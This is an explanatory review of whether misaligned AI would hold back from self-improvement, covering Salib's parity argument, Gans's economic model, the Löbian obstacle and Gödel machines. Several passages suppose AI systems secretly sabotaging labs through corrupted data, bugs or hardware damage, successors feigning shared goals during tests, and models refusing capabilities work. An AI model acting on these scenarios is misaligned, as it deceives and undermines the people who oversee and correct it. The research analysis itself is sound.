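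How much this helps depends on whether the same method would produce the same result again. In Salib's example it doesn't, because the successor discovers casting. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, present systems also understand their own weights no better than people understand the neurons in their heads, although later systems may learn to edit themselves or design successors that are easier to understand. For now, developers have the same files as the AI and can run the same experiments on copies.

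The gap in ability between the checker and the program it checks might be smaller for the AI. People may eventually have to judge a system far more capable than they are, whereas an AI can choose a successor only slightly more capable than itself. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes this point, but adds that the makers also begin with an AI not much more intelligent than they are, and that the first AI to match them has a similar task. The post concedes that such AI systems will eventually need to align much more intelligent ones, which is harder. Small steps don't reduce the total increase in capability, and errors can accumulate. If each of a hundred upgrades has an independent 99% chance of keeping the goal, the chance that the goal survives all of them is about 37%.

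The AI and its makers may also differ in how much risk they should accept. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of what it values if it stays as it is. An upgrade would raise this to 1,000 if the goal survives and lower it to zero if it doesn't. If the AI maximises its expected result, it should upgrade whenever the goal has more than a 10% chance of surviving. Suppose people would also gain 900 units from a successful upgrade but would lose 10,000 if it failed. They should insist on a chance of at least about 92%. The AI and the people could therefore agree on the upgrade's chance of success and still make opposite decisions.

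These figures are invented, and others would make the AI more or less cautious. An AI that already expected 900 units would need a 90% chance. One that expected its owners to scrap it next month would have almost nothing to lose. A reply in *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine foom* notes that a successor needn't share all of an AI's goals to be worth building, since its extra power might make up for the goals it lacked.

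The differences seem to favour an AI with a simple, explicit goal and a design it understands. They are much less help to a large trained network that doesn't know what it values. Whether the AI faces the same difficulty as its makers therefore depends on what kind of AI people build first.

### Salib's predicted plateau

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the fullest version of the parity argument that doesn't rely on mathematics. Salib first posted the paper in May 2023. It starts from the usual reasons for thinking that advanced AI threatens people: alignment is hard, any level of ability can go with almost any goal, and most goals give a system reason to seek power and resources. He argues that these are equally good reasons for an AI to fear a more capable AI, including an improved version of itself. (He says that words such as "fear" can be understood as metaphors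 for how the system behaves.)

He argues that an AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear the result. He also argues that the AI systems that gain this ability will probably recognise the danger and hold back, and that if they want to hold back individually, they can probably do so collectively.

The second claim depends on the order in which AI gains three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. The ratings below are Salib's first estimates of how dangerous each of the six possible orders would be to people, before he considers how likely each one is.

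| Order in which the capabilities emerge | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk recognition, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk recognition | Improves without pausing | High |
| Risk recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Risk recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
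| Alignment, risk recognition, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk recognition | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks that easier capabilities usually come first, and that recognising the risk is easier than self-improvement or alignment. To improve itself deliberately, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways. Knowing this is nearly enough to recognise the danger, but self-improvement also requires expert knowledge of machine learning. Alignment is harder still because aligned systems are apparently rare among capable AIs, so anyone trying to build one will first find many ways to build the other kinds. Salib adds that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

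AIs will therefore most likely learn to recognize the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. Salib concludes that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a fair chance to solve alignment before AIs do.

He also argues that most of the dangerous orders would be reassuring if they were likely. If AI tends to solve alignment before it can improve itself, alignment must be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should soon be able to align it too.

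This reasoning assumes that aligning a successor is about equally hard for an AI and for people. If an AI can preserve its own goals more easily than people can give it theirs, it may solve its alignment problem before they solve theirs. It could then improve itself safely by its own standards while remaining dangerous to everyone else. *If Anyone Builds It* says that an AI that fixes its flaws will use its own idea of what counts as a flaw. Salib's reassurance about these orders therefore depends on his argument that the AI has no special advantage.

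The ranking also depends on what counts as self-improvement. In the shorter version he posted on the Alignment Forum, Salib accepts that a narrow system might become superb at improving AI without being aware of its own goals, much as a chess program plays superb chess. He calls this possibility extremely dangerous, but his prediction covers only AI systems that decide for themselves, and in this case people would be directing the work.

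For the third claim, Salib suggests that AI systems could cooperate better than people do. They might show each other their code, or predict each other's plans because they are copies. There might be very few of them at first. They might also stop people from building superintelligence by corrupting research data, adding bugs or damaging hardware.

Showing code to another AI helps only if the other AI can use it to predict what the first will do. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that this may be hard. A similar problem is supposed to make these systems fear their successors. If they can read each other's intentions well enough to rely on a treaty, they may be able to read a successor's intentions too. Copies can cooperate without solving this problem, but only while they remain sufficiently alike. An AI that secretly sabotages laboratories to protect its position is not safe, even if it delays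 superintelligence.

### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion earlier by a different route. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) uses a "jungle" model, in which stronger agents take resources from weaker ones. People have strengths from 0 to 1, and *f*(*s*) describes how resources are distributed by strength *s*. An AI can acquire strength *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*) and then seize everything that weaker people own. Its net gain is the sum of those holdings minus *c*(*y*).

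For example, let *f*(*s*) be 2 at every strength and let *c*(*y*) be *y*²/2. The AI gains 2*y* − *y*²/2, which rises until *y* reaches 1, so it uses half a unit on power, seizes all 2 units and keeps 1.5 for paperclips. More generally, Gans proves that the AI takes everything if becoming slightly stronger always brings in more resources than it uses up.

Gans then assumes instead that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AI systems with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in accumulating power. This specialist would want the paperclip maker's resources and would be stronger, because the paperclip maker has no power of its own. Gans concludes that the paperclip maker would never switch the specialist on, because doing so would leave it with no paperclips. It would still employ a research specialist, which has no power to seize anything. The research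 specialist wouldn't switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason.

As Salib notes, this result needs two strong assumptions: that an AI can gain power only by creating a separate specialist, and that it can't align that specialist with its own goal. Gans discusses what happens without them. The paperclip maker might tell the specialist to gather resources, hand them over and switch itself off. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it might stay on and gather more power. This may happen with some goals, but he doesn't show that it must happen with every goal the paperclip maker could write. He also leaves open whether an AI could improve itself while remaining a single agent committed to its original goal. If so, it would be free to seek power again.

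In Gans's model, the paperclip maker knows that the specialist values power and refuses to build it for that reason. Nobody has to examine a program to learn its goals. The parity argument concerns a successor whose goals are uncertain, so Gans's model supports it only if the AI treats that uncertainty almost as seriously as a known conflict of goals.

Gans also claims that people can't be worse off if the AI remains powerless, because it can get resources only through voluntary trade. That claim is too strong. The owner of a steel mill might gladly sell its whole output to the paperclip maker, but everyone else who needs steel would have to pay more.

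### Would an AI really hold back?

*If alignment is hard then so is self improvement* states the parity argument in its simplest form. An AI about as intelligent as a person would realise that an improved version might not share its goals, and it would not modify itself unless it could rule this out. The post concludes that a misaligned AI can't improve itself rapidly unless it can also solve alignment.

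An objection is that people understand the danger and build more capable AI anyway. One commenter on the post wrote that if every agent avoided creating stronger agents with uncertain goals, we wouldn't have to worry about people doing it. An AI might be overconfident too, and another commenter warned that its mistakes could become harder to avoid as it grew more capable. It also couldn't wait for a guarantee every time, because an agent that refused all risk would never do anything.

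Salib attributes human recklessness largely to competition, which AI systems might handle better. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* gives another reason to expect more care from AI. People disagree about whether the danger is real, and their abilities stay much the same while they argue, but more capable AI systems should be able to settle the question. Another commenter points out that AI systems would be under pressure to believe that their alignment methods work, because that belief lets them continue their research.

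An AI could also begin with low-risk improvements. Several readers of Salib's forum post suggested faster processors, better models of the world, search tools and narrow AI systems that carry out tasks for it. Each success would give the AI more experience and might make it better able to check a deeper change. One reader proposed temporary copies that the AI would delete after each task, before they had time to develop different goals.

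Salib agreed that some changes are safer, but thought they were also less likely to transform an AI's abilities. He added that people don't usually worry about such changes when they build AI, so the comparison between AI and its makers still holds. He may be right about the comparison, but his prediction that AI will stop at the human level is wrong if safe improvements can take it well beyond that level. He also cited Nick Bostrom's argument that a large increase in speed can itself change how a mind behaves and what it prioritises. That gives a careful AI a reason to speed up gradually, but little reason to stay as it is.

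Another reader thought that an AI could keep backups and reverse any change that went wrong. Salib answered that a successor with different goals wouldn't want to restore the old ones. This problem is serious if the successor controls the backups, but less so if the old version stays in charge while it tests the new one in isolation. Even then, a capable successor might pretend to share the old version's goals until the test was over.

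Even if most agents refuse to build smarter successors, the rest may determine what happens. An AI that wants to maximise the amount of intelligence in the universe has no reason to fear a smarter successor with different goals. If ninety-nine systems refuse to build a successor and one doesn't care about the risk, that one may soon be the most capable. A careful system might then decide that refusing is pointless because a competitor will go ahead anyway. On this view, self-improvement continues until some generation of agents is strong enough to stop all the others, and that generation could be far more capable than humans.

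Role-playing exercises provide a little evidence. One commenter reports a game in which the AI characters, all misaligned, refused to create a superintelligence because they didn't think they could control it. Another participant describes what they took to be a different game, in which the American AI refused to improve AI further until the laboratories gave power to people it trusted. Since people played the AI characters, these games show that the argument can persuade someone imagining an AI's position, but they provide little evidence of what a trained model would do.

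### Systems that help to build their successors

The AI systems that now help with AI research are in a different position from the agents in these arguments. Claude, for instance, writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, but it doesn't develop its successor without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that people have to approve the results at each step. For example, they decide which algorithms from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to deploy and check the chip designs its AlphaChip produces.

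This makes Salib's prediction less reassuring but doesn't refute it, since the prediction concerns AI systems that make the decision themselves. Companies can use AI to build more capable AI without the AI considering whether its successor will share its goals. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* acknowledges that if a model did refuse, its developers could retrain it until it complied.

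Developers may come to rely on AI for alignment research as well. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that some researchers expect to automate all of it, from first idea to finished experiment. It quotes Jan Leike, an optimistic alignment researcher, as saying the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman yet. The article concludes that current systems can't be trusted to align themselves.

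A test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows what developers would want from such a system. In the question, a model learns that it is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals that the developers specified or make it loyal to the model's own values. The correct answer on the test is to choose the developers' goals, even if the model's own preferences are lost as a result.

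A model that made this choice sincerely would lose the paperclip maker's advantage of being able to settle for whatever goal it already had. It would have to find out what the developers meant by their specification and then check that the successor would act on it, which is the same job its makers had.

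## Why a proof-based agent cannot fully trust an equal

Suppose the paperclip maker acts only when it has a formal proof that the action will achieve its goal. It wants to build a second controller with the same rule, axioms and goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 that the paperclip maker can't approve this controller by the most natural argument, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The problem arises even though the paperclip maker wrote the controller's code itself and the code is short, which makes it hard to think of a safer successor.

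### The missing step

Call the paperclip maker A1 and the new controller A0. Both reason in a formal system T that contains Peano arithmetic. Let G be the statement that the factory achieves the goal. A0 takes an action *b* only if it has found a proof in T of "if A0 does *b*, then G". A1 follows the same rule, so it can't build A0 until it has a proof in T that A0's actions will lead to G. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also accept an outcome in which nothing important happens, in case A0 never finds a proof and never acts.)

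The natural argument has three steps:

1. If A0 does *b*, then T proves "if A0 does *b*, then G". A1 can prove this by reading A0's code.
2. If T proves "if A0 does *b*, then G", then that statement is true.
3. So if A0 does *b*, then G.

Step 2 is the implication Prov(C) → C, where C is the statement "if A0 does *b*, then G". By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it already proves C, which is the conclusion in step 3. A1 can therefore take step 2 only for actions it has already approved without relying on A0's judgment, and it doesn't need the argument for those actions.

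A1 could examine each of A0's possible actions, but then it would gain little by building A0. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published this work, calls reliable reasoning about smarter future versions "Vingean reflection". MIRI's *New report* explains the principle behind the name. An agent has to reason about a smarter successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. Step 2 was supposed to supply this abstract reasoning.

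In *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (Muehlhauser, 2014), the mathematician Nik Weaver illustrates the same problem with a spaceship. An agent wants to build the ship but first has to be sure that it won't blow up. It has an idea for a proof, and it writes a program to fill in and check the tedious details. The agent has already proved that the program works, so when the program reports success, the agent knows that a proof exists. But it still can't conclude that the ship is safe until it goes through the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

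The obstacle also arises for agents that don't demand a proof of success. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive it for an agent that has a default action and an untrusted program that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if the program proves that the suggestion has at least as much expected utility as the default. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent wants to assume that the successor's proofs are correct. By Löb's theorem, T supports this assumption only if T proves that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst action available. Accepting only proofs is enough to cause the problem, even though the agent handles uncertainty about the world with probabilities.

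### How Löb's theorem works

To prove the theorem, let C now be any statement and suppose that T proves Prov(C) → C. Gödel's coding method gives a sentence L for which T proves "L if and only if (Prov(L) → C)". In other words, L is equivalent to the claim that if L is provable, then C is true. T then proves each of the following lines, using the three conditions on provability set out earlier:

1. L → (Prov(L) → C). This is half of the equivalence.
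2. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → C). T proves line 1, so it also proves that line 1 is provable, and anything that follows from provable statements is provable.
3. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(C)). This follows from line 2 in the same way.
4. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). This is the third condition.
5. Prov(L) → Prov(C). This combines lines 3 and 4.
6. Prov(L) → C. This combines line 5 with the assumption that Prov(C) → C.
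7. L. Line 6 is the other side of the equivalence.
8. Prov(L). T has just proved L, so it proves that L is provable.
9. C. This follows from lines 6 and 8.

The argument uses the assumption only at line 6 but can't establish C without it. If T proved Prov(C) → C for every C, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

For some statements, T does prove the implication. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a game between two programs, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other will. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. If C is provable, both programs will find the proof they need and cooperate, so Peano arithmetic proves Prov(C) → C. By Löb's theorem, it then proves C, and the programs cooperate. The implication holds here because the existence of a proof makes the programs cooperate. By contrast, a proof that *b* leads to paperclips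 only makes A0 do *b*, and whether any paperclips follow depends on the factory.

Löb's theorem doesn't require arithmetic either. It also holds for belief if the agent can form self-referential sentences and meets the three conditions, which are common assumptions about belief: the agent believes whatever logic can prove, believes what follows from its beliefs, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. Many models add that a rational agent never believes a contradiction, which amounts to "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, even this modest assumption lets us prove 0 = 1. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that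 avoid the problem.

### Successors that get weaker

A1 can take step 2 if it has stronger axioms than A0. Suppose A0 reasons in a system T₀, and A1 reasons in T₁, which is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves about any whole number is true. Löb's theorem allows these axioms because they concern proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁. A1 can then complete the argument and build A0. An agent that reasons in T₂, which extends T₁ in the same way, can build one that reasons in T₁.

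This method works only a finite number of times. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches T₀ and can't use the argument again.

The successors also lose mathematical ability. Peano arithmetic can't prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that every Goodstein sequence ends, although it can prove that it has a proof for each starting number. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, an agent that uses T₁ can derive the theorem from this, because T₁ includes the assumption that those proofs are correct. The parent can therefore act on a plan that works only if the theorem is true, but its successor, which uses T₀, can't.

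Starting at an infinite level doesn't help. Let T_ω combine the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, for every whole number. An agent that uses T_ω can trust every one of those systems, but it can't trust T_ω itself. Its first successor therefore has to use Tₙ for some particular *n*. The agent can choose a million or a billion, but it has to choose a number, and from then on the level drops by at least one with each generation. An agent that starts one level higher, at ω + 1, can give its first successor T_ω, which delays the end by only one generation. Levels of this kind are called ordinals, and every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. (The usual proof that Goodstein sequences reach 0 relies on the same fact.)

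A finite chain might be long enough in practice. An AI that began at level one trillion and rewrote itself every second would take about 32,000 years to run out of levels. Its makers could reasonably accept such a high level, because anyone who believes that T₀ is sound also has good reason to believe that T₁ is, and so on up. But a puzzle about rationality remains, because each agent has to regard an exact copy of itself as less reliable than a weaker machine. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, keeping the old code is just another choice of successor, so the agent can't justify that either.

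### The danger of too much trust

An axiom that T itself is sound can be written, but adding it to T makes the system inconsistent. The system would then prove that any action achieves the goal, so the agent could do anything.

Fallenstein and Soares show what goes wrong with an example that needs no formal logic, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait with its code unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have good reason to believe that someone will press it later. It concludes that someone will press the button either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

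An agent that uses plain ZFC can't finish this argument, because it can't assume that its later reasoning will be correct, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus prevents a bad decision, and anyone who tries to remove the obstacle has to avoid reintroducing the paradox.

### Two partial repairs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that "tile", meaning that each approves a successor with essentially the same design, generation after generation, without loss of strength. They presented two ways to achieve this, each with a drawback.

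One way uses an infinite sequence of systems, relabeled so that T₀ contains axioms stating that T₁ is sound, T₁ contains axioms stating that T₂ is sound, and so on. Each agent can then trust the next, and no system has axioms stating its own soundness. This simple form fails because adding 1 to every index in a T₀ proof gives a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove that this always works. T₀ therefore proves that T₁ proves everything T₀ does. Since T₀ also has axioms stating that T₁ is sound, it proves its own soundness and is inconsistent.

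To block this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff added a condition to the axioms. Tₙ now states that Tₙ₊₁ is sound provided that *n* is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Suppose the systems are built on Peano arithmetic. Each agent can check the condition for its own *n* by calculation, and so trust its successor. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that the condition holds for every *n*, because that would prove ZF consistent. T₀ therefore can't show that shifting the indices always works, and it avoids the contradiction if ZF is consistent.

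This approach leads T₀ to prove a false statement. T₀ can still prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every *n*. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some *n*, which means that ZF is inconsistent. But T₀ can also prove that the condition holds for each particular *n*, so it never produces the contradiction in ZF that it proves exists.

This belief could make an agent fail at its goal. Suppose the goal is to make at least one paperclip at some time. One plan is to search through all ZF proofs and make a paperclip on finding a proof of 0 = 1. T₀ proves that this plan succeeds, so an agent that uses T₀ might adopt it. If ZF is consistent, the agent would then search forever without making a paperclip.

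Benja Fallenstein devised the other repair, called parametric polymorphism. It adds to T a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. It also adds an axiom for each statement about κ: if κ is greater than 0 and the new system proves the statement, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose A0 acts only on proofs that an action will be safe for κ steps. A1 can then conclude that A0's actions will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Because A0 starts one step later than A1, this gives A1 the κ steps its own rule requires. Both agents use the same system, so the systems do not get weaker from one agent to the next.

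The system is consistent if all of T's axioms are true of the whole numbers. The new axioms are vacuous when κ is 0. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is *n*. Then everything the system proves is also true when κ is *n*, which makes the new axioms true when κ is *n* + 1. By induction, all the axioms are true for every whole number κ.

With this repair, the agent can prove safety for only κ steps. An outside observer can see that the proof works for every value of κ and conclude that the agent will be safe for any number of steps. The agent can't draw this conclusion, and it is unclear what κ should mean to it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both constructions as technical demonstrations and didn't propose either as a set of beliefs for a real AI.

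Some oddity of this kind seems unavoidable if the agent must trust its successor about everything. Weaver told Muehlhauser that Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had since proved that the original problem has only "nonstandard" solutions. He connected this with procrastination, because an agent that can always hand its goal to a duplicate may belong to an endless line of agents that each pass the goal to the next.

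A narrower kind of trust works better. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of systems that prove only truths, so none of them has a false belief about ZF. Each system proves that the next one is right about statements of the form "this condition holds at every time," where a program can check the condition. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form if the environment is computable. An agent that uses these systems can justify an unlimited series of rewrites. Under suitable assumptions about computability, the method also works for an agent that maximizes discounted reward, because rewards in the distant future can change the total only slightly. It doesn't cover the goal that led to procrastination, which was that someone eventually presses a button.

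Such an agent still has to know something about its surroundings. For example, it has to prove that its action installs the successor and that the successor's default is at least as good as its own. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that a proof-based agent can tile when it models its world as a network of causes and effects with a specific structure.

### Accepting every instance but not the generalisation

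Nik Weaver, the mathematician in the spaceship interview, had already met a similar puzzle in the philosophy of mathematics. In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, he criticises a standard account of predicativism, the view that mathematicians should accept only sets they can build up from what they already have. On that account, a predicativist can accept each statement in a certain infinite series but can't accept that they are all true. Weaver finds this implausible. If we can show that a rational person would accept every statement in the series, that person should be able to see this too, and could then go further and assert that the whole series is consistent. In *Is set theory indispensable?* (2009), he also finds it hard to imagine what could lead anyone to accept every instance and reject the general claim.

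An agent confined to one formal system is in exactly this position. Let S be the system, and let A(*g*) be the statement that *g* is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S can prove that for every *g*, A(*g*) has a proof in S. If *g* isn't the code number of such a proof, a finite calculation in S proves A(*g*). If it is, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(*g*). But if S is consistent, it cannot prove "for every *g*, A(*g*)", because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

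Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a system could be "reflectively coherent", meaning that it proves a general statement whenever it proves that every instance of that statement is provable. Weaver's later paper, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, uses the argument about A(*g*) to show that no consistent system of the relevant kind can have this property.

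That paper sets out four situations, most adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which an agent should be able to act on a proof it doesn't have in front of it. Its proposal depends on the idea that a statement is "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification, which needn't be a proof in any particular system. The table compares two changes to the rule for when the agent may act.

| What the agent knows | What it wants to act on | Can it act if "provable" is good enough? | Can it act if "assertible" is good enough? |
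|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant that uses the same axioms has proved A | A | Yes | Yes |
| A proof of A exists but is too long to write out | A | Yes | Yes |
| Each A(*n*) is provable | A(*n*) for every *n* | No | Yes |
| Either A is true or A is provable | A | No | Yes |

Weaver's system has the axiom that if A is true, then A is assertible. Weaver deliberately leaves out the converse. The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and so is its own consistency. This doesn't violate Löb's theorem, because an agent using the system still can't conclude that A is true from A's provability. Instead, its makers program it to treat "A is assertible" as sufficient grounds for any action that A would justify.

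Lowering the standard for action would be reckless if the agent could then prove that falsehoods are assertible. Weaver shows that the agent can't prove this of any false statement of arithmetic if its starting axioms are true. Consistency alone isn't enough. For instance, if we start from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the resulting system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The agent's makers therefore still have to choose true axioms, and the agent can't check that choice for them.

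*A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) lets the system infer A once it has proved that A is assertible. This rule is weaker than the converse principle, that whatever is assertible is true. The paper explains that the principle is tempting because it seems obvious that no perfect justification could support a falsehood. But accepting the principle for that reason and then using it inside other justifications is circular, rather like a system affirming its own consistency.

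Delegation remains hard even with assertibility, because A1 has to approve in advance everything that A0 might do. Weaver can construct finite chains, in which an agent that accepts nine layers of assertibility ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …") can build a successor that accepts only eight. To make the chain infinite, he replaces nine with an unspecified number κ, so that each successor accepts one layer fewer but all the agents can prove equally much. An easier solution is to let the second machine prove theorems while the first machine takes all the actions. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

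Weaver told Muehlhauser that he preferred Fallenstein's approach to the other existing ones, but that "something essential is missing from our current problem description".

### A different problem from Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle limit what an agent can establish about its successor for different reasons. Rice's theorem concerns a procedure that has to judge every program, whereas the Löbian obstacle can arise with a single program, even if its code is simple and A1 understands it completely. A1 knows the rule by which A0 acts and can prove that A0 follows it. But A1 can't prove that the rule is good, because the rule relies on T and A1 can't prove that everything T proves is true.

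In the theorem that Moser and colleagues prove, a program defeats a gate by running it and doing the opposite of what it predicts. A0 contains no such trick and may even be an exact copy of A1. The remedies also differ. Engineers can avoid the hard cases of Rice's theorem by choosing programs that are easy to analyse, but this does not help A1, because A0 is already easy to analyse. Stronger axioms let A1 approve A0, but no axioms can yield a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs.

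The obstacle is also narrower than its name might suggest. A1 can approve a thermostat because it can prove directly what the thermostat will do. It could also approve a faster sorting routine in its own code if it required only that the new version behave like the old one, since it could prove that the two always give the same output. The obstacle arises when A1 has to show that a successor will achieve a goal and the only evidence is that the successor will act on proofs.

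The derivation does not depend on what the goal is. If we replace "the factory makes paperclips" with "people flourish", every step stays the same, and so does the gap at step 2. A benevolent AI that acts only on proofs therefore has no more difficulty trusting its successor than a paperclip maker that follows the same rule, which supports the parity argument. The partial repairs do depend on the form of the goal, but not on whether the goal is good for people. Fallenstein and Soares's sound systems work for "never harm anyone" and for discounted paperclip production, but not for "make a paperclip eventually".

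### Why study proof-based agents?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff didn't expect the obstacle to stop anyone from building AI. The post that announced their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes its content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The paper uses formal logic because logicians already have good tools for reasoning about it, although logic is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip.

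The post gives a practical reason to consider proof. Each statistical test leaves a small independent risk, and these risks add up, as in the example of the hundred upgrades. Proofs from true axioms leave no such risk, so something like proof may be appropriate for changes that could corrupt an AI's goals.

It also compares the work to chess. A program that could play perfectly with unlimited computing power would be a long way from Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. But someone who couldn't describe even that program would be too confused about chess to build a practical one. Similarly, people who can't say how an idealised agent should trust its successor are probably far from knowing how to build a real AI that keeps its goals while it modifies itself.

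One commenter argued that there are so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any one of them is very unlikely to be relevant. The commenter said one could equally well study the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own strategy. Yudkowsky replied that an exact model is useful even if it is wrong, because it lets researchers say precisely which features it lacks.

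The commenter's doubt now looks stronger in one respect, since the AI systems that write code and help with research don't wait for proofs before they act. MIRI also accepted in its announcement that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. But the obstacle would still matter to developers who wanted an AI to approve its successors with the certainty of a proof. To avoid it, they would have to give the AI stronger axioms than its successors, keep control of its actions in a fixed component, or let it act on something less than proof.

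Some recent work takes the last option. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* requires only approximate trust in a successor over a fixed number of steps. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a reasoner that makes revisable estimates might be able to trust itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) credits Armstrong with observing that agents who reason with probabilities also escape the obstacle.

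## Self-improvement by proof, by probability and by testing

The Löbian obstacle arises for agents that require a proof. A self-modifying agent could instead rely on its own probabilities, or install a new version because it did well in tests. Researchers have designed agents of all three kinds.

| The agent accepts a change when | What this guarantees | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| It has proved that the change is better | Every change is an improvement, if the axioms are true | Improvements it can't prove |
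| It expects more utility with the change than without it | Under strong assumptions, it never expects to gain by rewriting its own choices | Certainty about any particular change |
| The new version does well in tests | The new version passed those tests | Assurance about anything the tests leave out |

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a computer that can rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of its initial software is an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, which deals with the outside world. The other part searches for proofs. The machine also has a utility function, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life.

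The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and whatever the designers know about the environment. That knowledge can be probabilistic. The search then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that try to build proofs. Their instructions allow them to add an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, so they can't add an invalid step.
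2. Such a program can also write a candidate, which is a piece of code that would carry out a rewrite.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem". This states that running the candidate at a certain time gives higher utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search.
4. If so, and if there is still time, the machine runs the candidate at the stated time. The candidate may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

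Suppose a candidate rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's routines. The machine only has to prove whether making the rewrite has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility. That may be easy if the rewrite takes a second and the machine will run for years. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one.

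Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal". The alternative to switching is to keep searching, which might turn up a better candidate later, so a proof that switching is better also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. But a far better program may exist that the search would never find, or would find too late. The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, when it needs them to be true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's system T₀ is consistent if ZF is, yet it proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent with consistent but false axioms could similarly prove a false target theorem and make a harmful rewrite.

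He adds that later rewrites can't undo the benefit, because a proof about one rewrite must cover all the later rewrites that result from it. Such a proof is demanding, and the machine may not be able to find one. If the new software will also act on proofs from the same axioms, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle. It can avoid this obstacle when the rewrite is a faster routine that provably gives the same results as the old one.

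The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-building program a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. With ten possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so the search takes roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine can rewrite its searcher to reduce this delay, but it first has to find a proof using the slow version.

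### What a proof-checking gate misses

Schmidhuber acknowledges that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements it can't prove. Moser and colleagues make this precise for any gate that accepts a candidate program only with a proof, in a fixed sound system, that it is better than the current one. The gate always halts and never approves a bad change, but it misses infinitely many improvements.

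Their argument uses the simple score from before, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A program can go through all possible proofs and so list every change that the gate could ever accept, but no program can list every genuine improvement. If one could, we could take a candidate that scores 1 and list every current program that it improves on, which are exactly the programs that score 0. We can already list the programs that score 1 by running every program in parallel, so we could find any program's score by waiting to see which list it appeared in. Rice's theorem rules this out.

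The gate's list therefore leaves out infinitely many improvements. If it left out only finitely many, we could add them and complete the list.

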